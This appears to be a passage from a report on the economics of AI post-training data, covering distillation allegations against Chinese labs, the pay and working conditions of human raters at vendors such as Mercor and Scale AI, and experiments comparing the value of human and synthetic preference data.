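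One vendor earned about 2% of its second-quarter revenue in China, according to a New York Post report cited by People's Daily Online. At Mercor's June sales rate, 2% would be $40 million a year, and more than twelve vendors would each have to earn that much in China to reach the Forbes figure of $500 million. Either some vendors depend far more on Chinese customers or the Forbes figure is too high.

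Political pressure may reduce these sales. Michael McCaul, a US congressman, warned vendors to stop working for China if they want government contracts. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that Washington has restricted chips while ignoring data, and that existing law would allow it to stop the sales.

### Distillation as a way around the bill

A developer can avoid many of these purchases by training on the outputs of a model that another company paid to build. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory published in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models in breach of their terms of use, and said this had shortened development and reduced the cost of training. They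 called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out "the true cost of the data".

The price of the tokens would add little to that sum. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude. At $15 per million tokens, the collection would have cost about $195,000 if each exchange contained 1,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens each, it would have cost just under $2 million, or 1.4% of MiniMax's annual spending on research computing. The large saving comes from not having to hire the experts, run the experiments or train the teacher model. Experiments would be needed to show how much of a teacher's ability a student model can acquire this way.

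The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but those models came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions, so using them can't have added to the cost of the $5.6 million run. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, were available in time.

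China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the day after the advisory appeared. Chen and Li (2026), in the state-run Global Times report *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote a spokesperson who called distillation a common, neutral technique that US companies also use. The ministry had already said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Chen and Li object that the advisory contained no evidence. But Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who studies competition between the US and China, had told a Senate committee in April that there was "strong evidence" of Chinese companies distilling American models.

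The ministry's reply mainly disputes whether the practice is wrong, which doesn't affect whether it saves money. Denain and Wu looked for signs of savings in the companies' accounts. A company that can learn from its rivals should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take a larger share of its computing. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

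### From company totals to a $10,000 run

Semafor's *Why Jensen Huang was right to warn about China's AI capabilities* (2025) reported that a new Moonshot model had cost only $4.6 million. Small sums like this attract attention because they seem to show that a few million dollars is enough to build a leading assistant, but they can't be compared directly with the totals in company accounts, which cover more kinds of work and often more than one model.

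| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | Chip rental for DeepSeek-V3's final post-training |
| $5.6 million | Chip rental for all of DeepSeek-V3's final training |
| Over $50 million | Post-training Llama 3.1, including staff and data |
| $141 million | A year of research computing at MiniMax, all models |
| About $1 billion | A year of data annotation at one leading developer |
| $5 billion | A year of research computing at OpenAI, all models |

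Including the cost of experiments narrows the gap for training as a whole. If V3's final run took the same share of research computing as final runs did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, V3's total research computing would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the shares describe whole companies over a year.

Including the cost of experiments would close very little of the gap between the post-training figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1. Final runs took about 8% of Olmo 3's post-training GPU-hours. If the same share applied to V3, its $10,000 would rise to $125,000, still only 1/400 of Lambert's minimum for Llama 3.1. Some of the remaining difference may be real, since Llama 3.1's post-training also used a different recipe. But Lambert's estimate consists mainly of salaries and data, which DeepSeek's $10,000 excludes.

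## What the people who write and rate the answers report

The main evidence on how long raters spent on an answer, and how much of that time went unpaid, comes from what raters have told unions, journalists and courts. Neither can be estimated from a vendor's revenue.

### The work

The simplest task is comparison. Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for Google through the vendor Telus, described it in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. Google runs the same search through two versions of its algorithm, and Gill ranks the results by how well they meet the user's need. Other workers in the report rate chatbots' replies, and one had become skilled at checking them for accuracy, tone, grammar and relevance.

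Newer tasks require more writing. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next*, a 2026 feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. 凤凰网 published a Chinese translation, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, the same year. According to Dzieza, chatbots trained on ratings sounded clever but remained unreliable, except in programming, where a computer can test the code. AI companies therefore began paying professionals to define good work in other fields precisely enough to test for it.

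One worker, whom Dzieza calls Katya, joined several hundred people on a project at Mercor. For each task, she wrote a question that a user might ask, the ideal answer, and a rubric, which is a detailed checklist of what made the answer ideal. This took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. On other projects, workers grade rubrics or use them to judge a chatbot's answers. Some also write out the reasoning behind an ideal answer in the style of a chatbot thinking to itself.

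For example, a bakery owner might ask for a letter to a customer whose wedding cake arrived late. The rubric might require an apology, the correct date, a refund offer and fewer than 150 words. A reviewer might strike out a fifth criterion, "sounds warm", because two people could apply it differently. If the model's letter meets three of the four remaining criteria, it scores 0.75, which reinforcement learning can use as a reward.

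Review can be slow and contentious. Fowler, a screenwriter whose essay Longreads excerpted, waited in line on a 24-hour Zoom call to discuss a task with a reviewer. A business specialist on Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, told the union researchers that a reviewer with no business background had marked down an answer. Managers often advised workers to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of appealing.

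Some projects accept only questions that the current model gets wrong, and finding them takes ingenuity. A retail specialist tried to make a model fail by asking it for inventory dashboards.

Several of Dzieza's interviewees did work that seemed to concern conversation. In her second project, Katya judged chatbots' exchanges with real users for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Ernest, a former online tutor, listened to recordings at a tenth of normal speed and marked to the millisecond when each speaker started and stopped. He guessed that this would help an AI take turns naturally, but nobody had confirmed it.

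### From outsourced labelling to recruited professionals

In January 2023, TIME reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, under a contract with the outsourcing company Sama. OpenAI wanted the labels for a filter that would detect such text. This labelling was separate from the work of the about 40 contractors who wrote and ranked answers for InstructGPT. Just Tech's *Data Work and Its Layers of Invisibility* also reports pay below $2 an hour for data workers at companies such as Sama and on online platforms, most of them in Asia, Latin America and Africa.

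By October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Experts made up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform. *Humans in the machine* (Bianet, 2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more, and *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) describes platforms recruiting professionals at $100 or more.

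| Workers | Dollars per hour | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourced and platform workers, mostly in poorer countries | Under 2 | General estimate (Just Tech) |
| Part-time US employees of vendors | 14.60 | Median in a 2025 survey (AWU-CWA and TechEquity) |
| US independent contractors | 20.50 | Median in the same survey |
| Full-time US employees of vendors | 21.00 | Median in the same survey |
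| Copywriters recruited for Mercor | From 45 | Advertisement (凤凰网) |
| Software engineers | Up to 120 | Advertisement, October 2026 (PYMNTS) |
| Condensed matter physicists | 170 | Advertisement, October 2026 (PYMNTS) |
| Civil rights lawyers | Up to 400 | Advertisement, October 2026 (PYMNTS) |

The advertised rates are hourly, so annual earnings also depend on how many hours a worker gets. At $100 an hour, a professional would need about 226 hours, or less than six full-time weeks, to earn the $22,620 a year that the union report calculates for its respondents. None of these sources records how many hours the professionals typically get.

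Mercor began by matching software companies with engineers abroad, and changed its business after AI developers kept asking for experts to produce training data. It now says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. A weak job market helps it recruit them. Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, reported in August 2025 that postings had fallen more than 16% in a year while applications per job had risen 26%. Handshake also launched a scheme that year to connect job-seekers with AI training work.

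Vendors still use low-paid workers as well as the professionals. SOMO, a research organization that studies multinational companies, identified 30 vendors that supply data work for large technology companies. Twenty have headquarters in the United States, but much of the work is done in poorer countries. Workers with advanced degrees don't always get expert tasks. One with a PhD told the union researchers that a vendor had advertised for biologists, then given them almost entirely the same work as people without advanced degrees.

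### A survey of US data workers

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The two organizations tested the questions on union members, then recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and worked a median of 29 paid hours a week. The report's annual figure of $22,620 is the product of these two medians and 52 weeks. It is only a rough guide to a typical respondent's earnings, because it assumes work in every week of the year and combines medians from two separate questions. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly for food and health care.

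Unpaid waiting lowers the effective hourly wage. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% said their employer paid for this time. Someone with 29 paid hours at $15 an hour earns $435 a week. Three unpaid hours of waiting reduce the effective wage to $13.59 an hour, and eight reduce it to $11.76. Only 22 respondents had calculated their own effective wage, and 73% of them believed it had fallen below the legal minimum at some point.

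Vendors also make workers bear some of the cost of training and checks. Of the respondents, 53% were not paid for taking qualification tests, and 26% were not paid for training. Vendors had suspended 31%, usually without pay. One Outlier worker lost access for three months until a manager intervened, and concluded that an automated system had flagged them without good reason.

Only 14% of the workers surveyed said the standards for keeping their jobs were completely clear. Of the 69% who had to finish tasks within an estimated time, more than half said the estimates were often too short for accurate work.

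The report also says that vendors "regularly" gave 87% of respondents tasks for which they lacked adequate training, but that figure counts everyone who didn't answer "never". Forty-six percent said it happened several times a week or more, and another 37% said at least once a month. The 46% figure is still high, but it is the better estimate of how many respondents faced this routinely. The report also gives two different figures for the share of independent contractors, 19% in one place and 23% in another.

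These percentages may not represent all workers because of how AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited respondents. Workers with grievances may have been more likely to answer, and people outside the networks may have been less likely to see the survey. Some respondents rated search results or moderated content, so their conditions may differ from those of people who write for chat assistants. The report contains no replies from the vendors or their clients. Respondents also valued remote work and flexible hours, which let some people with disabilities or caring duties earn a living, and many wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved.

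WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a larger survey, answered by more than 5,000 platform data workers, which suggests that this workforce is varied. Many respondents were highly educated, and the researcher, Ter Hoeven, divided them by motive into explorers, enthusiasts, supplementers and dependents. An unexpected suspension harms someone who depends on the work far more than someone who does it out of curiosity.

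### Complaints about Mercor, and its replies

Katya was saving for a deposit on a flat when her first project stopped, two days after she joined. A supervisor announced a few days later that it was over. Another offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes later. A third project resembled the first but paid $8 an hour less, and she also had to make the model fail in the same amount of time.

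Almost every worker Dzieza interviewed said that a project's demands grew while the time allowed shrank and the pay fell. Fowler reported being hired for and dismissed from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor told Fowler's publisher that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change", and other companies replied similarly. That could still mean very short notice if the client ends a project without warning.

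Mercor has also defended a pay cut, according to AI Productivity, a site openly hostile to the company. Mercor reportedly offered lower rates on a project that followed one with about 5,000 workers, saying that the new project had "steadier task volumes" and would let people work more hours. Even at the lower rates, workers could earn more per week if they got the extra hours.

Workers also complain about monitoring. Those at Mercor install a program called Insightful, which records their time to the second and tracks what they do on the computer. Mercor may deduct time that the program classes as unproductive. The company says it needs the software to record hours accurately and to prevent workers from cheating by using AI to do the work.

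The time-tracking software may also make the records less accurate. Chris, a television writer, feared being dismissed for working slowly, so he turned Insightful off while he read instructions and worked unpaid whenever he went over the time limit. If he logged three and a half hours for a task that took five, he would really earn $31.50 an hour instead of the advertised $45. Managers would also think the task took three and a half hours, and might set the next deadline to match. Vendors' revenue and developers' expenses don't include this unpaid work.

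Most of these accounts come from people who used false names because they feared losing work for speaking. Their contracts also restrict what they can say. One Mercor agreement, as translated by 凤凰网, lets workers say only that they provide expertise in a field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Workers who discover the client's name may not tell even their colleagues. On public forums, some workers invent code names for projects that already have them, such as "Poe" for a project called Raven. Journalists can compare many accounts but can seldom check them against a client's records, and workers with no complaint have less reason to contact journalists.

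### Lawsuits over pay and employment status

In the United States, independent contractors don't have employees' right to a minimum wage and overtime. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things: that it doesn't control how the person works, that the work lies outside its usual business, and that the person runs an independent business doing that kind of work.

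Steve McKinney, a former contractor, sued Scale AI under these rules in December 2024. According to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, McKinney alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, reduced their pay when tasks ran past its time estimates, and moved them to lower-paid projects without notice. Scale disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale in California between December 2020 and February 2026. At last report, the court had given it preliminary approval.

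King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers in such cases, presents the settlement as a sign that Scale's position was weak. That is a reasonable guess about why Scale settled, but the company denied liability and settled before trial, so the court never decided whether its raters were employees.

Chloe Agape filed another suit against Scale in May 2025, alleging wage theft. The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of the company on the same day, Gazetteer SF reported.

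Mercor faces a similar challenge in a federal court in Texas. *White v. Mercor*, filed in May 2026, accuses the company of misclassifying more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June, Mercor asked the judge to let a private arbitrator decide the dispute instead of the court (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). That request is the latest reported step, and it doesn't address whether Mercor misclassified the workers.

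### How working conditions can affect the data

Some workers describe time limits that put pressure on accuracy. A Telus worker reported having five minutes to check videos that could last three hours, and said the company would not pay for extra time. A former Outlier worker had to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback in five minutes. People working this fast probably judge more by length, polish and confidence, which they can see at a glance, and miss errors deep in the text. But these accounts don't include the ratings, so they can't confirm this.

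Pay rules can influence what workers look for. On one Outlier project, workers had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. Under such a rule, a sensible worker would reuse tricks that had worked before, so the client would learn less about new weaknesses.

Changing instructions cause a different problem. An AI fact-checker in Florida described three or four revisions in quick succession and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of all unusable work. If a vendor revises its rules halfway through a project and keeps the earlier labels, two raters can follow their instructions perfectly and still contradict each other. A reward model trained on both sets of labels would then learn from contradictory judgments.

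Until late 2024, Google encouraged raters to skip specialized answers they weren't qualified to judge. It then told them to rate the parts they understood. AWU-CWA and TechEquity, citing TechCrunch's reporting, warn that the change could make Gemini less accurate. The effect would depend on whether Google gave these partial ratings less weight.

These judgements can be hard. In the same report, a rater in Arkansas described as "completely false" a model's suggestion that ginkgo could control tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that some psychiatric drugs cause. Yet according to the American Academy of Neurology's 2013 guideline, a ginkgo extract was probably useful for some patients. The model may still have overstated the evidence, but a rater would need to know the research to judge by how much.

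Suddenly ending or changing raters' work wastes what they have learned. One GlobalLogic worker had spent a year becoming good at evaluating a model's answers when the company changed her tasks without warning. The survey's respondents had worked for their current employer for a median of one year. New raters can learn the criteria, but a developer that often replaces its raters will probably get less consistent labels, at least for a while.

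Raters also use AI, sometimes because a manager tells them to. Andrew Lauzon, who rated Google's models through GlobalLogic, recalled being told to ask Gemini about unfamiliar subjects instead of spending an hour researching them himself. If Gemini makes a mistake, the rater may approve the same mistake in the answer being checked, and the developer will record that approval as a human judgement.

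Vendors that sell human expertise forbid workers to use AI, but deadlines make it tempting. The retail specialist's time limit fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her question harder for them. She then asked another chatbot whether the question sounded machine-written and had it disguise the style. Employees at data companies told Dzieza that they struggle constantly to filter out AI-generated work, but nobody in the article estimates how much gets through.

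Both Dzieza and the union report connect this to model collapse, the deterioration researchers have observed in models trained on other models' output. Collapse doesn't follow automatically, since developers deliberately use large amounts of generated data and filter it. The more specific problem with a hidden chatbot answer is that the developer has paid for an independent human check and hasn't received one. The harm also depends on the task. The retail specialist's question was still useful if the model really failed on it, whereas an AI-written ideal answer could train the model to repeat another model's errors.

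None of these accounts shows a hurried or machine-written label affecting a finished assistant. The worker usually doesn't know which model the label was for, and a reviewer or an automated filter may have removed the label. An outsider would need both the vendor's review records and the developer's training data to trace a faulty answer to its source.

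## Experiments that compare ways of spending a fixed budget

Researchers can find out how labels affect a finished assistant by training copies of the same base model on different data and comparing the results. If they also keep the total price the same, they learn which data is the better purchase.

### The cheap assistants of 2023

In early 2023, several university groups seemed to show that a good assistant cost almost nothing beyond its base model. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 demonstrations written by people and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 more for less than $500. Training LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on these took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

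LMSYS made *Vicuna* (2023) by training LLaMA 13B on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. The computing cost about $300, and the conversations were free. LMSYS announced that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, because GPT-4 gave Vicuna's answers to 80 questions a total of 638 points and ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The ratio of the two scores overstates the weaker model's quality. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 gave LLaMA 13B, with no post-training, 513 points, which is 74% of ChatGPT's total. GPT-4 also rated ChatGPT's answer as better than Vicuna's on 55% of the questions.

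In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with users. If so, a small amount of post-training might be enough. To test this, they trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 demonstrations. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of tasks. Crowdworkers rated the model's answers to 300 prompts at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and text-davinci-003's in 65%.

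Tests on a 7B model, scored by ChatGPT on a six-point scale, suggested that quality mattered more than quantity. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average score by half a point, while using up to 16 times as many filtered examples made no difference.

Zhou and colleagues also tested conversation, which few experiments of this kind do. LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations contained no dialogues, and in ten live conversations the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 multi-turn dialogues and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The test was small and the researchers graded their own model, but the gain from 30 examples is large. It suggests that the base model could already follow a conversation and that the added dialogues mostly taught it to use that ability.

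### What imitation transferred

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) asked what models like Alpaca and Vicuna had learned. They trained GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers then tested the models on factual questions with known answers, on which ChatGPT scored 31.

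| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

Training on broad conversations made the models less accurate on facts but made them sound much more like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation 81%, close to the 83% rate at which ChatGPT matched its own earlier choice. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong.

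Crowdworkers without specialist knowledge could easily miss such errors. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends when Gudibande and colleagues used it as the judge, which weakens the claim that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Alpaca's developers had also noticed that their model invented facts more often than text-davinci-003 did, and that it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

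The last row of the table shows that imitation could transfer knowledge when the examples matched the task. The 6,000 targeted examples closed 64% of the gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT on all tasks would take an enormous and far more varied collection of its answers, or a better base model.

The teams behind DeepSeek-V3 and Olmo 3 later had both much stronger base models and large sets of worked reasoning from other models to train them on. Training on this reasoning raised Olmo 3's scores in mathematics, science and programming, so imitation can pass on more than style. The 2023 study's warning about evaluation has held up better than its pessimism about imitation. The study had also tried only instruction tuning on finished answers, and it noted that using the stronger model to supply feedback might work better.

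### Demonstrations or preference pairs

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) used more than 1,000 training runs to find how best to divide a data budget between demonstrations and preference pairs. They tested budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples, with demonstrations making up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each. Every model went through instruction tuning and then DPO, skipping a stage only if its budget included no data for it.

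The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with smaller versions down to 1 billion parameters as a check. The researchers trained and tested a separate model for each of four tasks:

| Task | Training data | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing forum posts | Human summaries and comparisons | Win rate against a reference summary, judged by GPT-4o |
| Helpfulness | Answers that people had rated | Win rate against a reference answer, judged by GPT-4o |
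| Following precise instructions | Synthetic | Share of instructions followed, checked by a program |
| Grade-school mathematics | Synthetic, from GPT-4o | Share of correct final answers |

Training only on demonstrations worked best with fewer than about 1,000 examples. Above that, models generally improved as the share of preference pairs rose, as long as some demonstrations remained. On summarization, helpfulness and mathematics, models trained on 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as models trained on 20,000 examples with 75% demonstrations.

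The smaller set contained 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 pairs, and the larger one contained 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs. The extra 13,750 demonstrations and 1,250 pairs produced no measurable improvement. At $1 per human demonstration and $0.67 per human preference label, two of the prices that Raghavendra and colleagues quote, the smaller set would cost about $3,800 and the larger about $18,400.

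OpenAI's split of the data for InstructGPT was close to the better one. Demonstrations made up 28% of the 45,932 prompts used for instruction tuning and the reward model, although each ranked prompt yielded several comparison pairs.

Using no demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. In one test problem, a pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels together, and the heels cost $33 for one pair and twice that for the other, so the boots cost $104. Llama 3.1 8B gave an answer of $200 with no working. After DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, it produced some steps, then kept repeating a meaningless line. A version trained on 1,000 demonstrations set out the steps properly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. The version trained on 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 pairs got the right answer.

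Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this "cold start" to DPO's penalty for departing far from a reference model. When the reference is the base model, which seldom reasons in steps, the penalty discourages step-by-step answers. Lowering it helped a little. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations first helped much more, improving mathematics results by 15–20%, because the reference model then wrote in the required format. Instruction following depended less on this first step.

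These results also limit LIMA's claim about quantity. With instruction tuning alone, the models kept improving as the number of demonstrations grew, whereas LIMA's scores had levelled off. However, ChatGPT had scored LIMA's answers for general helpfulness, while two of the four newer tests count correct results. Models may need only a few examples to produce answers that look right, but many more to get more problems right.

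### How prices change the division

The main comparison measures the budget in examples, which assumes that a demonstration and a preference pair cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues then recalculated the results for other prices. Their own synthetic mathematics data had cost $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference label, a ratio of about 2:1, and they also tried ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Favouring preference pairs after some initial instruction tuning remained the better choice unless the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than pairs.

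Reaching the threshold of 1,000 examples would cost $500 to $1,000 if people wrote the demonstrations, at the prices quoted in the study, but only $2.30 if GPT-4o wrote them. The advice to buy only demonstrations therefore matters mainly to developers who pay people and have little money.

Computing added little to the cost. Instruction tuning on 10,000 mathematics examples took about an hour on a rented chip and cost $1.75, or $0.000175 per example. The paper gives a figure of $0.00001, which appears to be an error. The computing cost per example is negligible compared with the price of a human label, but about a sixth of the price of a synthetic preference label.

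The price of the mathematics pairs leaves out the cost of 1,000 demonstrations, which the researchers first used to train a Llama model to produce answers worth comparing. Synthetic demonstrations add little to the price, but a developer who paid people to write them would need to add several hundred dollars. The study also treats prompts as free and trains for one skill at a time, so a general assistant that must learn many skills might need a different division of the budget.

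### Human or synthetic pairs at equal cost

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference data at the same dollar cost. They trained three base models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, for helpfulness or for summarizing forum posts. They instruction-tuned each model on the preferred answers and then ran DPO on the preference pairs.

The human data came from existing collections, which the researchers priced at $1.30 per pair. For the synthetic data, an 8B model played a randomly chosen persona, wrote a conversation of one to three turns or a forum post, and produced two answers. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, picked the better one. This cost $0.0102 per pair for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization, so the same budget bought very different quantities:

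| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summarization pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

A judge model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 prompts with reference answers from the test collections. Synthetic data matched or beat every human source at every budget where the researchers tried both. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, and then it levelled off. Adding more could even make a model worse. At $1,000, the helpfulness win rate of Olmo 3 7B fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that stopped in mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that a model soon has little left to learn from a single small generator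 and a single judge.

Models trained on HelpSteer3, the best source of human data for helpfulness, stayed close to the untrained baseline at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, they beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarization, human data did not catch up with synthetic data for any of the three models.

Small amounts of human data could also make a model worse. Qwen2.5 7B won 41% of its summarization comparisons before training, but only 20% after training on $300 of human data. It took $7,800 of human data to bring the win rate back to 42% and $15,600 to raise it to 53%, which was still below what synthetic data achieved for a few hundred dollars.

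The paper's abstract overstates the finding when it claims that human data needs a budget roughly two orders of magnitude larger to match synthetic data on helpfulness. The $13,000 tier, where human data had caught up, is 33 to 65 times the $200–$400 at which synthetic data did well. Nobody tested helpfulness between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have caught up well below $13,000.

Nearly all the money for synthetic data went on judging. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56 and judging them cost $1,052.67, because Qwen3 32B judged every pair 32 times. A single vote agreed with the majority 91.9% of the time on average. Using one vote would have cut the price per pair from about one cent to about a twentieth of a cent, but made the labels noisier.

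### Splitting the money between people and models

A developer might hope to combine the strengths of both by dividing the budget. The difference in price makes this harder than it sounds. If a share $\alpha$ of the money goes to human pairs at $1.30 and the rest to synthetic pairs at $0.01, the numbers of pairs are in the ratio

$$\frac{n_{\text{human}}}{n_{\text{synthetic}}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{0.01}{1.30} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{1}{130}$$

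For a budget of $13,000, this gives:

| Share spent on human data | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs | Synthetic pairs per human pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 650,000 | 130 |
| 90% | 9,000 | 130,000 | 14.4 |
| 95% | 9,500 | 65,000 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 13,000 | 1.3 |

Splitting the budget evenly between human and synthetic data produces a dataset that is more than 99% synthetic, so Banerjee and colleagues tested only splits that spent 95% to 99% of the money on human data. Averaged over two runs, almost every mixture did worse than the better pure source, and several did worse than both. On summarization, Llama trained on mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons, against 59% with human data alone and 72% with synthetic data alone.

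Adding synthetic pairs seems to have done harm. The 99% mixture contained 9,900 human pairs, almost as many as the 10,000 in the purely human run, so a shortage of human data can't explain the result. The two sources may have taught conflicting habits. Models trained on human summaries wrote 213 tokens on average and models trained on synthetic ones wrote 92, but those trained on mixtures wrote only 37. The researchers advise developers to use only one source, though they tested only random mixtures and leave open whether a few well-chosen human labels would do better.

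### How far the comparison can be trusted

The price of human data is an estimate based on a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. The researchers applied it to collections whose examples average from 180 to 1,052 tokens. The pattern was the same at prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per sample. At $5, Interconnects' lower estimate for a human label, the $13,000 tier would have cost $50,000, so a more realistic price would probably make human data look like even worse value.

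Using an AI judge is a more serious limitation. Two of the researchers checked gpt-oss-20b by labelling 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge's choices matched theirs 72% and 76% of the time. On summarization, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, not far above chance. The finding that human data never catches up on summarization therefore depends on a kind of judgment on which the two researchers often disagreed.

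The judge's instructions may have widened that gap, because they required it to reject summaries that were longer than the post or repeated passages, whatever their content. Base models tend to ramble, and a few hundred human examples may be too few to teach them to stop. The first $100 of synthetic data, about 5,200 examples, may have been enough to do so.

The helpfulness instructions specified useful and inoffensive answers but did not mention accuracy. A model could therefore win comparisons by imitating ChatGPT's style without matching its knowledge, as Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023. A high win rate for $200 shows that a model quickly learns from synthetic data to give answers a judge likes, but it is weaker evidence that the answers are correct. The mathematics test in *Balancing the Budget* avoids this weakness by counting right answers.

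Both experiments trained models of 8 billion parameters or fewer with LoRA, which saves computing by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. A stronger generator might raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping, and a larger base model might respond differently to either source of data. When Banerjee and colleagues priced the synthetic data, they left out the cost of training the models that wrote and judged it.

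### What makes a human label good

The human datasets differed so much that "human data" is too broad a category to budget for. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) left all three models scoring below their untrained baseline for helpfulness. Its labels come from votes on Reddit comments, which depend on wit and visibility as well as helpfulness, and its answers read like forum posts. Restricting the data to four serious question-and-answer forums and to clear winners didn't solve the problem. HelpSteer3, which did much better, contains answers from assistants, compared by annotators who followed explicit guidelines.

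LIMA's training data also came largely from forums, but Zhou and colleagues removed Stack Exchange answers written in the first person, answers that were too short or long, and references to other posts. They also picked the Reddit stories by hand. LIMA's emphasis on quality has therefore held up better than its figure of 1,000 examples.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human judgement to direct automatic labelling instead of pooling the two. They collected 40 million existing preference pairs, over 99% containing text written by models, and tried to find and correct the bad labels. The work produced reward models rather than assistants.

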